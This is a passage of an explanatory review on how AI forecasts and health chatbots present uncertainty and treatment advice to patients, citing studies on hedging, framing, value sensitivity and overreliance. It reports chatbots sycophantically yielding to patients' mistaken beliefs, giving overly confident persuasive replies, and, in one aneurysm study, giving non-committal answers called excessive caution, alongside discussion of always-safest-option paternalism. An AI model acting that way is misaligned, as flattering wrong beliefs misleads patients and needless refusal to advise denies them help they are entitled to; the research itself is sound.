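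Büchter and colleagues think readers confuse how well a treatment works with how good the evidence for it is. All the summaries gave response rates as numbers, which may have distracted readers from the cautions. The researchers cite a focus-group study in which women assumed that any data in numbers and graphs must be of good quality. An AI forecast, given as a number and often a graph, invites the same assumption.

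They suggest putting the caution before the number, though they did not test this, and explaining what the caution means for the reader. They cite a trial of drug information boxes (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2011) in which explanations of this kind changed people's intentions to take a new drug by 12 and 19 percentage points. For the knee model, "less well tested in people over 80" could become "we have results for only 12 people over 80, so at your age this number is little better than a guess". If the number is that unreliable, it may be better not to give it.

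### A range beside a single number

People often avoid options whose probabilities they don't know, a tendency called ambiguity aversion. In Daniel Ellsberg's classic example from 1961, a person can win a prize by drawing a red ball from one of two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of red and black. Most people pick the first urn, though they have no reason to think the second contains fewer red balls. *Evidence that perceptions of and tolerance for medical ambiguity are distinct constructs* notes that people also differ in how ambiguous they find the same medical information.

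In an Australian experiment in May 2020, 805 people faced a similar choice between two imaginary treatments for COVID-19. They read that two medical studies had tested each treatment. For the first treatment, both studies put the chance of being cured at 50%. For the second, some participants read that both studies gave a range of 35% to 65%, and others read that one study gave 35% and the other 65%. The researchers also varied the framing, so half the participants read about the chance of being cured and half about the chance of remaining ill. Because all the figures centre on 50%, the framing did not alter the odds.

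Participants generally preferred the treatment with the single figure. Conflict between the studies put them off more than a shared range did, even though the estimates ran from 35% to 65% in both cases. Conflict also lowered their trust in the studies more. The "remain ill" wording lowered trust in all the studies but made people less averse to the uncertain treatment. With that wording, the preference for a single figure over a shared range was no longer statistically significant. The wording did not noticeably change how much worse conflict was than a shared range.

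These effects are larger than any in the kidney or tinnitus experiments, probably because the Australians saw a precise option and an uncertain one side by side. Büchter and colleagues suspected that uncertainty would matter more when people compare treatments. If so, a decision aid that gives a range for surgery and a single figure for waiting will push knee patients towards waiting because its forecast looks more certain. The forecast for waiting is often the less reliable one. A fair display gives a range for both options, calculated the same way.

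When two forecasts conflict, the system should find out why before it shows the woman a range or an average. If a risk model gives her 70 in 100 and her chatbot gives 50, for example, the two figures may refer to different patients or different outcomes. The chatbot's figure may also have no tested model behind it, in which case the system should disregard it.

### When a chatbot says "I'm not sure"

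Chatbots usually express uncertainty in words. In an early experiment on how people respond, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024, *I'm Not Sure, But*) asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four of the eight right. Half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" in one group, and with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" in another.

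| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with "I'm not sure" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with "It's not clear" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Saying "I'm not sure" significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. The impersonal phrase had weaker effects that could be due to chance, although the two phrases did not differ significantly from each other on either measure.

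The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. Within the "I'm not sure" group, people were about as accurate on answers without a hedge (73.6%) as on those with one (75.7%), probably because the occasional hedge made them more careful throughout. Participants also reported searching the internet more often when an answer came with a hedge. Such wariness is useful with a system that is wrong half the time, but today's chatbots do much better on such questions, and the same wariness could lead people to reject more right answers than wrong ones.

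A later experiment, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), tested messages about the risks of using chatbots for health information. The messages made people trust chatbots less on every measure, including their willingness to follow the advice. But people's confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot barely changed. That confidence was already fairly high, and confidence is a poor guide to skill, so it's unclear whether the messages improved people's judgment.

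Hedges would be more useful if models used them when the answer was doubtful. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites Ulmer and colleagues (2025), who found that language models use few hedging words, and Harsha and colleagues (2023), who found that models' confidence ratings averaged 94% regardless of the quality of their explanations. It also describes a training method from Eikema and colleagues (2025) that makes hedges better match a model's uncertainty.

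Even a well-placed "I'm not sure" is too vague for a prognosis. The medical questions in Kim and colleagues' experiment had right answers, so "I'm not sure" could only mean that the answer might be wrong. If a chatbot tells the woman "I'm not sure whether your knee will improve", she can't tell whether it means the ordinary uncertainty of a 30 in 100 forecast or a defect in the model that produced the forecast. The chatbot should give the model's figure and then state any problem with it.

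### The case for telling patients less

Ambiguity aversion is an argument against giving the range. Some patients will turn down a good operation because the forecast sounds vague, when they would have accepted it if told only "70 in 100". Other objections are to giving some patients any forecast at all.

A forecast can cause distress. The cautions in the kidney experiment did not increase worry, but none of the participants were facing the decision in real life. In the Australian experiment, the "remain ill" wording had a larger effect on more anxious participants' trust in the uncertain treatment.

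Expectations can also make symptoms worse, which doctors call a nocebo effect. In a trial by Nicola Mondaini and colleagues (2007), men took finasteride for an enlarged prostate. Of those warned about sexual side effects, 44% reported at least one, compared with 15% of those not warned. Some of the warned men may just have been more willing to mention a problem. For chronic pain, Al-Harthy (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based prognostic modeling in temporomandibular disorders and chronic orofacial pain*, argues that a label such as "high risk" can feed catastrophic thinking in vulnerable patients and affect how they experience and cope with pain. The review offers no trial evidence for this. It also reports that none of the prognostic models it examined for jaw and facial pain had been checked for calibration, so a patient could be harmed by an inaccurate risk estimate.

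Some people don't want to know the odds. A man may be content to have his knee replaced on his surgeon's advice and not want to hear about the 30 in 100.

The nocebo argument is strongest for pain and other symptoms that patients report themselves, and much weaker for the spread of a cancer. It is also partly about wording, and Al-Harthy recommends giving a range instead of a verdict, such as a "30–50% chance of significant improvement" with conservative care, along with things the patient can change, such as sleep and stress. A patient with ambiguity aversion dislikes vague odds and is entitled to act on that dislike. Hiding the range would get her to accept the operation by making the evidence look better than it is.

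English and Scottish law already allows for patients who don't want to know. In *Montgomery*, the Supreme Court accepted that a doctor need not discuss risks with a patient who makes clear that she doesn't want to discuss them. It also allowed doctors to withhold information that would seriously harm a patient's health, but warned them not to abuse this exception, which is unlikely to cover ordinary worry about an operation.

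The system should ask patients how much they want to know before it shows any result. It could offer a number, a general idea in words, or no forecast for now, and let them change their minds later. It has to ask everyone, because if it asked only when the news was bad, patients would soon learn what the question meant. The answer may also differ by topic, since someone may want to know her chance of walking without pain but not her chance of dying. A chatbot should be especially careful, because a person who asks how long the stitches stay in has not asked for her odds of lasting pain.

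A patient who declines the numbers still needs to know that the operation can fail and that she could wait instead, because otherwise she isn't really choosing.

### When the range could change the choice

Patients who do want a forecast may not all need its range. As with an unstable forecast, the range matters only if it includes the patient's threshold, the lowest chance of success at which she would have the operation. Suppose the forecast is 70%, with a range of 50% to 85%. A patient who would accept surgery at 40% would make the same choice anywhere in that range, so the system can mention it briefly. For a patient who needs 60%, the range could change the choice, so the system should tell her about it before she decides.

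This does not mean she should refuse. If she cares only about her overall chance of a good result, 70% is still the best estimate, and it is above 60%. The range matters to her for two other reasons.

She might be able to narrow it. Suppose, to keep the sum simple, that the true figure is either 50% or 85%, with weights of 3/7 and 4/7 so that the average is 70%. A good result is worth 100 points, and declining is worth as much to her as a 60% chance of one, or 60 points. Deciding now to have surgery gives her 70 points. If a further test could reveal the true figure, she would have the operation at 85% and decline at 50%, which gives

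$$\tfrac{4}{7}\times 85+\tfrac{3}{7}\times 60\approx 74.3.$$

The test is worth about 4 points to her, minus whatever she loses by waiting for it. It is worth nothing to the patient with the 40% threshold, because she would have the operation whatever the result.

The other reason is that she may dislike ambiguity in itself. *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* analyses such preferences with a formula that, for this example, comes to

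$$V=\sum_i w_i\,\varphi(p_i),$$

where the $p_i$ are the probabilities that might be right, the $w_i$ are their weights, and $\varphi$ is a curve that flattens as $p$ rises. The flattening makes a disappointing probability count for more than an equally large pleasant surprise. With a straight line for $\varphi$, only the average of 70% would matter. With $\varphi(p)=-1/p$, which is a fairly strong aversion, the uncertain 70% is worth the same to her as a known 65%, so she would still have the operation. Someone who looked only at the worst case would treat it as 50% and decline. The paper finds that aversion to ambiguity about a treatment's effects makes people less inclined to have it. The sum here treats the value of declining as known, though, and if the forecast for waiting is just as uncertain, her aversion may count against both options.

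Few patients could name their threshold, so a program can instead ask the woman whether she would have the operation if 50 in 100 people like her improved, and then whether she would if 85 in 100 did. If her answers match, the range doesn't affect her choice. If they differ, she and her surgeon should discuss why the range is so wide and whether anything could narrow it before she has to decide. They should also discuss this if she hesitates at 50, because the ends of the range are estimates too.

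## Giving advice that follows the patient's values, not the wording of the question

Many patients who have heard the forecast and its range will then ask the chatbot what they should do. The answer should depend on what the patient cares about, and it should not depend on how she happens to phrase the question. The man and the woman with bad knees provide a simple test. Suppose both have a 75% chance of a good knee after surgery. By the crude sum used earlier, he should have the operation and she should wait, and each of them could describe the forecast to a chatbot in two ways:

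| | "75 in 100 get a good knee" | "25 in 100 do not" |
|---|---|---|
| Man: present knee worth 40, recovery costs 10 | Surgery | Surgery |
| Woman: present knee worth 60, recovery costs 25 | Wait | Wait |

Good advice changes with the patient's values, which differ between the rows of the table, and stays the same when only the wording changes, as it does along each row. Developers have to test for both, because a chatbot that recommends surgery to everyone would pass a test of wording alone. A chatbot that agrees with whatever each user seems to want could still give the right advice in all four cells by luck.

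### Gain and loss wording

Framing affects the advice language models give as well as the choices people make. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with FRAMEBENCH-HPS, a set of 2,880 prompts covering 240 scenarios in four domains: health care, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. In one health scenario, a person is considering a treatment that a doctor has recommended for a chronic condition. The gain version gives a 60% chance that the treatment will lead to a positive health outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. Other versions use a neutral wording or change the chance of a positive outcome to 20%, 40% or 80%. The model must answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

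Across seven models, the answer differed between gain and loss wording in 32.4% of the groups of matching prompts. Of these changes, 98.1% involved "uncertain", and direct reversals between "yes" and "no" occurred in only 0.63% of groups. In about 92% of the changes, loss wording moved the advice one step away from the action, either from "uncertain" to "no" (60%) or from "yes" to "uncertain" (32%).

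| Model | Released | Groups in which the advice changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 32.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2025 | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2025 | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 2025 | 21.6% |

The oldest model did by far the worst, but even the best models changed their advice in more than a fifth of groups. These figures combine all four domains, so the rate for health questions alone could be higher or lower.

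"Uncertain" was arguably the right answer to the health question, because the prompt left out the chance of improving without the treatment, the side effects, and what the person wanted. A change to or from "uncertain" therefore matters, because it means the wording helped decide whether the user got a "yes" or "no" that had no proper basis.

### Stating both outcomes first

The most effective remedy in the study was to rewrite the probability before asking for advice. Whichever figure the user gives, the system puts both into the prompt, as a 60% probability of a positive outcome and a 40% probability of no positive outcome. Zhang and colleagues call this probability canonicalisation. They tried it on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 32 scenarios written in more conversational language.

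| Prompt | Advice changed between gain and loss wording |
|---|---|
| Conversational question | 34.2% |
| The same, with an instruction to rely on the underlying probabilities | 22.8% |
| Both probabilities stated | 6.7% |

When the researchers repeated a conversational question in exactly the same words, the advice changed 7.1% of the time. Measured against that baseline, canonicalisation removed practically the whole framing effect, because it makes the gain and loss prompts identical and leaves only the model's ordinary variation.

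Outside an experiment, it is hard to find the probability in what a patient types. "My surgeon says most people do fine" has no number for a program to complete, and "my neighbour's operation was a disaster" doesn't give a probability. A system with its own validated forecast can avoid this problem by including the full table of outcomes in every prompt.

Zhang and colleagues point out that consistent advice can still be bad. It can also be biased in one direction. People who see both the positive and negative figures choose much like people who see only the positive one, so developers should check whether a chatbot does the same.

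### Leading questions and extra evidence

Patients also ask questions that suggest an answer. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both from late 2025), pairs of questions such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Each model answered both questions from the same clinical trial summaries, and a separate model judged whether the two answers reached the same conclusion.

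The conclusions matched 72.0% of the time. When the researchers asked the positive question twice, they matched 76.2% of the time, so the leading wording accounts for only about 4 percentage points. The second figure is arguably more worrying, because the same question and the same trials produced different conclusions in almost a quarter of pairs.

Leading questions had a larger effect when the user kept pressing. In one set of conversations, the user asked about the treatment, mentioned a friend's good or bad experience, drew a conclusion, and finally thanked the chatbot for its advice to go ahead or to avoid the treatment. Answers in a positive and a negative conversation agreed 70.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for two positive conversations. GPT-5.1 was one of two models for which the gap did not generally widen with each message. Models were no more or less susceptible to leading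 questions in plain language than in technical language.

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested whether wording matters less once a model has read more about the options. They used models from 2024 and 2025 that answered without a reasoning step. One scenario offered a choice between saving 200 of 600 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. The loss version described the first option as 400 certain deaths. Without further information, the models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points more often under gain wording.

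The researchers then let each model read two, three or four cards about matters such as cost, timing and the worst case. The gap was usually smaller with cards, but it was reliably below 10 points in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and card limit. With four cards, the gap fell from 62 points to 4 for GPT-4.1 but rose from 60 to 66 for GPT-4o-mini. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, so part of the improvement may have come simply from pushing the models towards the safe option.

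Chandramouli and Gernand also cite a contrary finding. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models and found that gain and loss wording hardly affected reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but strongly affected models built for conversation. However, the choices were gambles for money, and a model that calculates the average payoff of each gamble will reach the same answer in either wording. A model can't make a similar calculation about treatment until someone supplies the patient's values. That may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro chose consistently in the gambles but changed its advice in 32.6% of the FRAMEBENCH groups. Its rate fell to 14.1% with the conversational prompts, the lowest of the three models tested on them, so reasoning may still help somewhat.

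### Mistaken beliefs

A patient's beliefs and values should affect the advice differently. If the woman with the bad knee tells a chatbot she cannot face months of recovery, its advice should take that into account, but if she says an artificial knee lasts only five years, it should correct her. Chatbots are known to tend to agree with their users, which is called sycophancy, and this can make them accept both statements.

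Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, tested how a patient's mistaken beliefs affect a model's answers. A simulated patient described each of 1,273 cases from a US medical licensing question set, either neutrally or while insisting on a plausible wrong answer. Six models from 2024 then chose among four options. The models' accuracy was 7 to 39 percentage points lower when the patient insisted on a wrong answer. GPT-4o fell from 82.3% to 73.8%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 64.0% to 25.0%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

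For every model, more than a third of the errors matched the patient's belief. This is weak evidence by itself, and much less convincing than the drop in accuracy, because each question had three wrong options and random errors would match about a third of the time.

Warning the models about bias helped little. Having a second model, o1-mini, read the finished conversation and give the final answer raised accuracy by roughly 10 to 39 points for most of the models, although some of the gain may have come from o1-mini being better at such questions. The questions mostly had a right answer, unlike choices between reasonable treatments, and the models are now old. Dividing the work could still help when treatment is optional. One model could talk with the patient and record what matters to her, and a separate step could compare the options using her stated values and a validated forecast.

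### Advice to frightened patients

People with an unruptured brain aneurysm are often anxious, and may fear the repair, leaving the aneurysm alone, or both. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 67 patients with unruptured aneurysms from an Australian hospital service. A panel of specialists had advised monitoring for 49 of them and repair for 18. The researchers gave every case to ChatGPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro in four voices, ran each version five times, and counted the majority answer. The table shows how many cases each model recommended for repair, with non-committal answers in brackets.

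| Voice | ChatGPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician describing the case | 29 (0) | 23 (0) | 32 (0) |
| Patient, neutral | 29 (0) | 24 (4) | 21 (4) |
| Patient afraid of repair | 29 (1) | 15 (13) | 24 (1) |
| Patient afraid of leaving it untreated | 32 (0) | 19 (7) | 20 (6) |

In all four voices, ChatGPT recommended repair significantly more often than the panel did. Gemini did so only when the question seemed to come from a clinician. A surgeon who tests Gemini with a case summary will therefore get a misleading idea of the advice patients receive from it.

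When non-committal answers are excluded, the models agreed with the panel in 72% to 80% of cases, but a program that always advised monitoring would have agreed in 73%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.34 and 0.51.

Most recommendations stayed the same when the question was asked in a different voice. Some of the changes were in the type of repair. Surgeons can clip an aneurysm through an opening in the skull, or fill it with coils through a tube in an artery. ChatGPT recommended coils in 12 cases and clipping in 17 when the clinician asked, but coils in 28 and clipping in 4 when the patient asked and was afraid of leaving the aneurysm untreated. When the researchers added anxiety to the patient's neutral account, 18 recommendations across the three models moved away from the panel's choice and 10 moved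 towards it.

The panel is a useful but imperfect benchmark. It came from one hospital, and another group of specialists could reasonably have decided some of these cases differently. A panel's decision also can't show which option best fits a particular patient's values.

This affects how to judge Claude's 13 non-committal answers to patients who were afraid of repair. Narayan and colleagues see them as excessive caution when a patient most needs clear guidance. However, in ten of those cases Claude had recommended repair to the neutral patient, and it stopped doing so when the patient said how much they feared the procedure. Fear of an operation is relevant to a preference-sensitive decision, but it may pass once someone explains the operation, so the best response would be to ask about the fear before giving advice.

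Counting an AI's recommendations can miss a change in its tone. When patients were afraid of leaving the aneurysm untreated, 85% of Gemini's replies opened with empathy. Its replies to these patients also had more confident wording and fewer hedges than replies from any other combination of model and fear the researchers analysed. Such kind and confident replies may be persuasive even when the recommendation is a close call.

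### Where a chatbot starts and how far it moves

ChatGPT's lean towards repair is a default orientation, meaning how strongly a chatbot leans towards or away from intervention before the patient states a preference. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) measured default orientation and how far stated values changed it. The study's two cases were based on notes about Americans with Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. One patient was on chemotherapy and had no regular doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

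Each case ended either with no stated preference or with one of 12 statements, for example that quality of life mattered more than length of life. With four models, this made 104 trials. The models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were, from 1 to 5. The value sensitivity index for a statement is

$$\text{VSI}=\frac{|a_{\text{value}}-a_{\text{none}}|}{4},$$

where $a_{\text{value}}$ is the rating with the statement, $a_{\text{none}}$ is the rating without any preference, and 4 is the largest possible change.

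| Model (all from 2025) | Default aggressiveness | Mean index | Moved in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.18 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 62.5% |

All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but on average those values shifted the recommendation by only 13% to 27% of the possible range. (The paper also gives the shift as 3% to 7%, which doesn't fit its index.) A phrase like "since quality of life matters most to you" therefore doesn't show that the preference affected a chatbot's advice. A patient can check by starting a new chat, stating the opposite preference, and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

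A low index can be appropriate. For instance, a patient's wish to be closely involved in decisions need not make the treatment more or less aggressive, and statements of this kind had the smallest effect, at 0.09. Statements about risk tolerance had the largest, at 0.31. The advice should also hardly move if one option is best for almost everyone. The direction in which the advice moves is therefore easier to interpret than the size of the index. Eight of the 12 statements had a clear expected direction. Across the two cases, that gives 16 combinations, and in six of them Gemini 3 Pro's advice did not move in the expected direction.

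Basu also tested six changes to the prompt, using GPT-5.2 and the heart case. Two changes, asking the model to score each option against the patient's values and asking it to disclose its default lean, raised the number of shifts in the expected direction from four out of eight to five. Asking it to list the patient's values first slightly lowered the index. None of these differences was statistically significant.

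The study is a pilot because it used only two cases, ran each trial once and had the models rate their own advice. Its results could one day go on a label disclosing an AI system's default values, an idea proposed at a symposium on AI in health care. But GPT-5.2 rated its default advice at 4 in the heart case and 3 in the cancer case, so one label for the whole model would mislead patients.

### One set of values for millions of patients

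Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, ran a larger test of both wording and values. They wrote 50 medical dilemmas, each with two defensible options, and put them to 12 models in January 2026 and to 25 American doctors over the following months. With three of the models, they also changed the ethically important sentences in each case. Paraphrasing those sentences changed the recommendation less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when they reran the original text. Reversing the values in them changed it 23% of the time.

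The models therefore responded more to values than to wording, as they should. Still, more than three-quarters of the recommendations stayed the same when the patient's wishes were reversed. Some of them should have stayed the same, since other facts in a case can outweigh a patient's wishes about one aspect of it, but the experiment doesn't show how many. The low figure for paraphrases is also compatible with the FRAMEBENCH results, because nearly all the changes in FRAMEBENCH involved the answer "uncertain", which these models couldn't give because they had to pick one of two options.

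The doctors often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them favored the same option. Yet in 82% of cases, a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten. A patient who finds one surgeon too eager to operate can see another, but everyone who uses the same chatbot gets advice that leans the same way. Chandak and colleagues suggest that consulting several models might widen the range of views. Someone would then have to choose the models and decide how to combine their answers, and those decisions also involve values.

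A model's leanings can also change when the company updates it. In July 2026, the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest model in any of these studies, though OpenAI has released others since. Its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in 6 of the 50 cases. It gave patients' autonomy an estimated weight of 12%, compared with 6% for GPT-5.2 and 44% for the doctors. These weights are rough because they depend on how the options were labelled with the values they serve, and doctors who labelled them independently agreed only 59% of the time.

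### Whether to recommend at all

Chandak and colleagues instructed the models in that study to choose between two options. When they removed the instruction, ten of the models still recommended one of the two in about 99% of their answers. Developers who want models to respond differently will have to design for it, and there are three main possibilities.

NHS England's position is that decision aids should not make a recommendation. Koliou and colleagues similarly say such tools are meant to improve deliberation, not to increase uptake of surgery. This position reflects a worry about machine paternalism, which means acting in what one takes to be a person's best interests, against that person's own preference. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* argues that AI could bring paternalism back into medicine by replacing the patient's values with those of the programmers. Its example is IBM's Watson for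 Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how much they lengthened life and ignored quality of life.

An AI system can also be paternalistic by being too cautious. Hofmann (2026), in *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, cites the argument that a system built to put avoiding harm above everything else denies people the right to take risks voluntarily. A patient who has a knee replaced accepts a small risk of serious harm in the hope of walking comfortably, and a chatbot that always favoured the safest option would never support that choice.

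But an answer without a recommendation can still be biased. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* warns that apparently neutral language can omit an alternative or steer a patient towards a value-laden choice. A patient who asks what to do may also want help deciding, and could reasonably feel that the chatbot has ignored the question if it replies with another table of probabilities.

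Patients often ask doctors for a direct recommendation, and few could do even a rough calculation themselves. But it is hard to know whether a recommendation fits the patient. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* discusses Alice, who would accept harsh chemotherapy if it let her live to see her granddaughter born. Even an algorithm that maximises length of life might not serve that goal. It might advise comfort care, or it might advise chemotherapy that wouldn't keep her alive until the birth. Alice and her doctor therefore can't decide whether to follow the algorithm just by knowing what it maximises, and they need reasons they can examine.

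Some evidence also suggests that the recommendations aren't good enough yet. In a feasibility study, *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, specialists rated most outputs acceptably safe, but agreement on the recommended treatment was low. The study concludes that the aid may help patients prepare for an appointment but is not ready to recommend treatment by itself. A direct answer may also carry more weight than it deserves because, as Di Palma and colleagues point out, AI can affect which recommendation appears authoritative.

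**A conditional recommendation.** This links each option to the values that would favour it. It is the best default for optional treatment, provided that the conditions tell the patient something. "If avoiding surgery matters most to you, avoid surgery" is true of every operation and helps nobody. A useful condition is one that she can compare with her own life. With a 75% chance of a good knee, surgery comes out ahead when the value of the present knee and the cost of recovery add up to less than 75 points. A chatbot could put that in words:

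> Surgery fits better if your knee spoils most of your days and you could manage without driving for some weeks. Waiting fits better if you could live with the knee for another year, or if nobody else can drive your husband. Which is closer to your situation?

Once she has answered, the chatbot can be more direct. It could tell her that waiting seems to fit better, mainly because of the driving, but that surgery would be the better choice if someone else could drive for two months. In the rough calculation, that help might reduce the points deducted for recovery from 25 to 10. Surgery would then be worth 65 points to her, compared with 60 for her present knee. Because the chatbot has explained its recommendation and what would reverse it, she can see where it has misunderstood her, if it has.

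The scoring guide for *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test for health chatbots, rewards systems that respect stated preferences and involve the patient in choosing between alternatives instead of deciding for them. Chatbots may not do this without prompting. In *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, all three models scored lowest on patient-centredness, almost a point below comprehensiveness, because they tended to treat the patient as someone to inform rather than as a partner in the decision.

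Chatbots should not make their advice conditional on the patient's values when treatment is no longer optional. A chatbot should tell a man with a strangulated hernia to go to hospital at once, without first asking how he feels about surgery.

### Predicting what a patient would want

If a recommendation depends on the patient's values, a system might try to predict them instead of asking. The idea comes from the care of people who cannot decide for themselves, such as those who are unconscious. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) traces its development. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical model that would use characteristics such as age, education and religion to estimate which treatment a person would want. More recently, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model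 trained on the patient's own emails, posts and medical records.

Relatives also have to guess what the patient would want. In hypothetical scenarios, they are wrong about a third of the time, and many find the responsibility distressing. Rid and Wendler saw three possible roles for a tool that predicts the patient's preferences. Its prediction could inform the discussion, settle the matter unless a relative objects, or settle it unless there is a compelling reason to think the prediction conflicts with the patient's values.

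Critics doubt that such predictors would be accurate enough, and some point out that what people post online may not reflect what they really want. Funer and Hempeler object that even a very accurate prediction is only evidence about a preference, whereas a deliberate choice is an act of self-determination. They therefore rank a patient's earlier stated wishes above any prediction, and want developers to do more to help people record those wishes while they can.

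For optional treatment the objection is even stronger, because patients can nearly always say what they want. A predictor might also draw the wrong conclusion from past patients' choices. If women who care for a husband have often turned down knee surgery, some of them may have wanted it but had nobody to help at home. A system that treated their refusals as preferences would advise the next woman to wait, when it should ask whether she could get help.

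Prediction could still help a chatbot choose its questions. It could mention that people who look after a partner often worry about the weeks of recovery, and ask the woman whether she does too. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations can already make such guesses, even if nobody calls them preference predictors. If a chatbot remembers from last spring that she did not want an operation, it should tell her so and ask whether that is still true, since her knee or her husband's health may have changed, or she may have changed her mind.

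## Preventing overreliance by patients and clinicians

Patients often follow a clear recommendation when the reasons given match what they have said about their lives. This is overreliance if the forecast behind the advice is wrong, or if the forecast is right but the advice leaves out something that matters to the patient. Underreliance is the opposite mistake, ignoring a sound forecast. A warning that made people distrust every forecast would reduce overreliance but cause underreliance, so studies need to measure both.

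### Comparing decisions before and after advice

The standard way to measure reliance on AI is to ask people for their own answer, show them the AI's answer and let them change their minds. The informative cases are those where only one of the two answers is right. In those cases, people should switch if the AI is right and keep their own answer if it is wrong.

Two studies of doctors in dermatology used this method and got very different results. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists each rated 24 pictures of skin lesions from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), saw the AI's rating, and could then change their own. The researchers had made the AI wrong about 5 of the lesions. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*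 (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw answers from CORA, a language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds.

| | Lesion pictures | Questions with CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI was right: doctor switched | 139 of 1,384 (10%) | 110 of 171 (64%) |
| Only the doctor was right: doctor kept own answer | 487 of 569 (86%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |
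| Accuracy before and after advice | 64%, then 65% | 71%, then 83% |

The dermatologists looking at pictures mostly ignored the AI, even when it was right. The doctors using CORA benefited far more, but they also abandoned about a third of the correct answers that CORA contradicted.

The gain in accuracy is roughly

$$a\,r-b\,(1-s),$$

where $a$ is the share of all cases in which only the AI is right at first, $r$ is how often people then switch, $b$ is the share in which only the person is right, and $s$ is how often they then keep their answer. For the lesion pictures this comes to 0.259 × 0.100 − 0.106 × 0.144, or about 1 percentage point.

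A gain in accuracy doesn't rule out overreliance. The AI was right about 79% of the lesions, so dermatologists who copied it every time would have raised their accuracy by 15 percentage points. They would also have abandoned every correct answer that the AI contradicted.

When the answer is a probability, researchers can also measure how far people move towards the advice. This is the weight of advice:

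$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{second answer}-\text{first answer}}{\text{AI's answer}-\text{first answer}}.$$

A surgeon who puts the chance of a good result from knee surgery at 60%, sees a forecast of 80% and moves to 65% has given the forecast a weight of 0.25. The dermatologists' average was about 0.1. Küper and colleagues counted any mark from 41 to 60 as wrong, so a doctor who moved from 20 to 55 on a malignant lesion didn't count as having switched. This rule may exaggerate the underreliance a little, but with an average weight of 0.1, few doctors can have moved that far.

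### Why a wrong forecast is harder to notice than a wrong diagnosis

Both studies used questions with a right answer. A biopsy can show that the AI was wrong to call a lesion benign. But if a tool forecasts an 80% chance that a patient's knee will improve and it doesn't, the forecast may still have been correct, because an 80% chance means that about 20 in 100 such patients won't improve.

Suppose the true chance of improvement is only 65%, not 80%. A surgeon who follows 20 of these patients would see about 13 improve instead of 16. But even if the 80% were correct, 13 or fewer would improve about 9% of the time, so the surgeon could reasonably put the result down to bad luck. A count of 100 patients would be stronger evidence, but few surgeons keep one and patients can't. If the 80% were correct, 65 or fewer of those 100 would improve less than once in 1,000 times, so such a result would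 be very hard to explain as bad luck.

Patients and clinicians also never see what would have happened under the other option. If the woman with the bad knee has surgery and improves, she will probably trust the tool, even if she would have improved without surgery.

Reliance on a forecast is hard to measure because nobody can mark a single probability right or wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by using fictional patients whose probabilities they set themselves.

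### A wrong classification that doctors did not correct

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments, with 105 and 118 doctors. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The classification was meaningless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups. At the end, the doctors rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 to 100.

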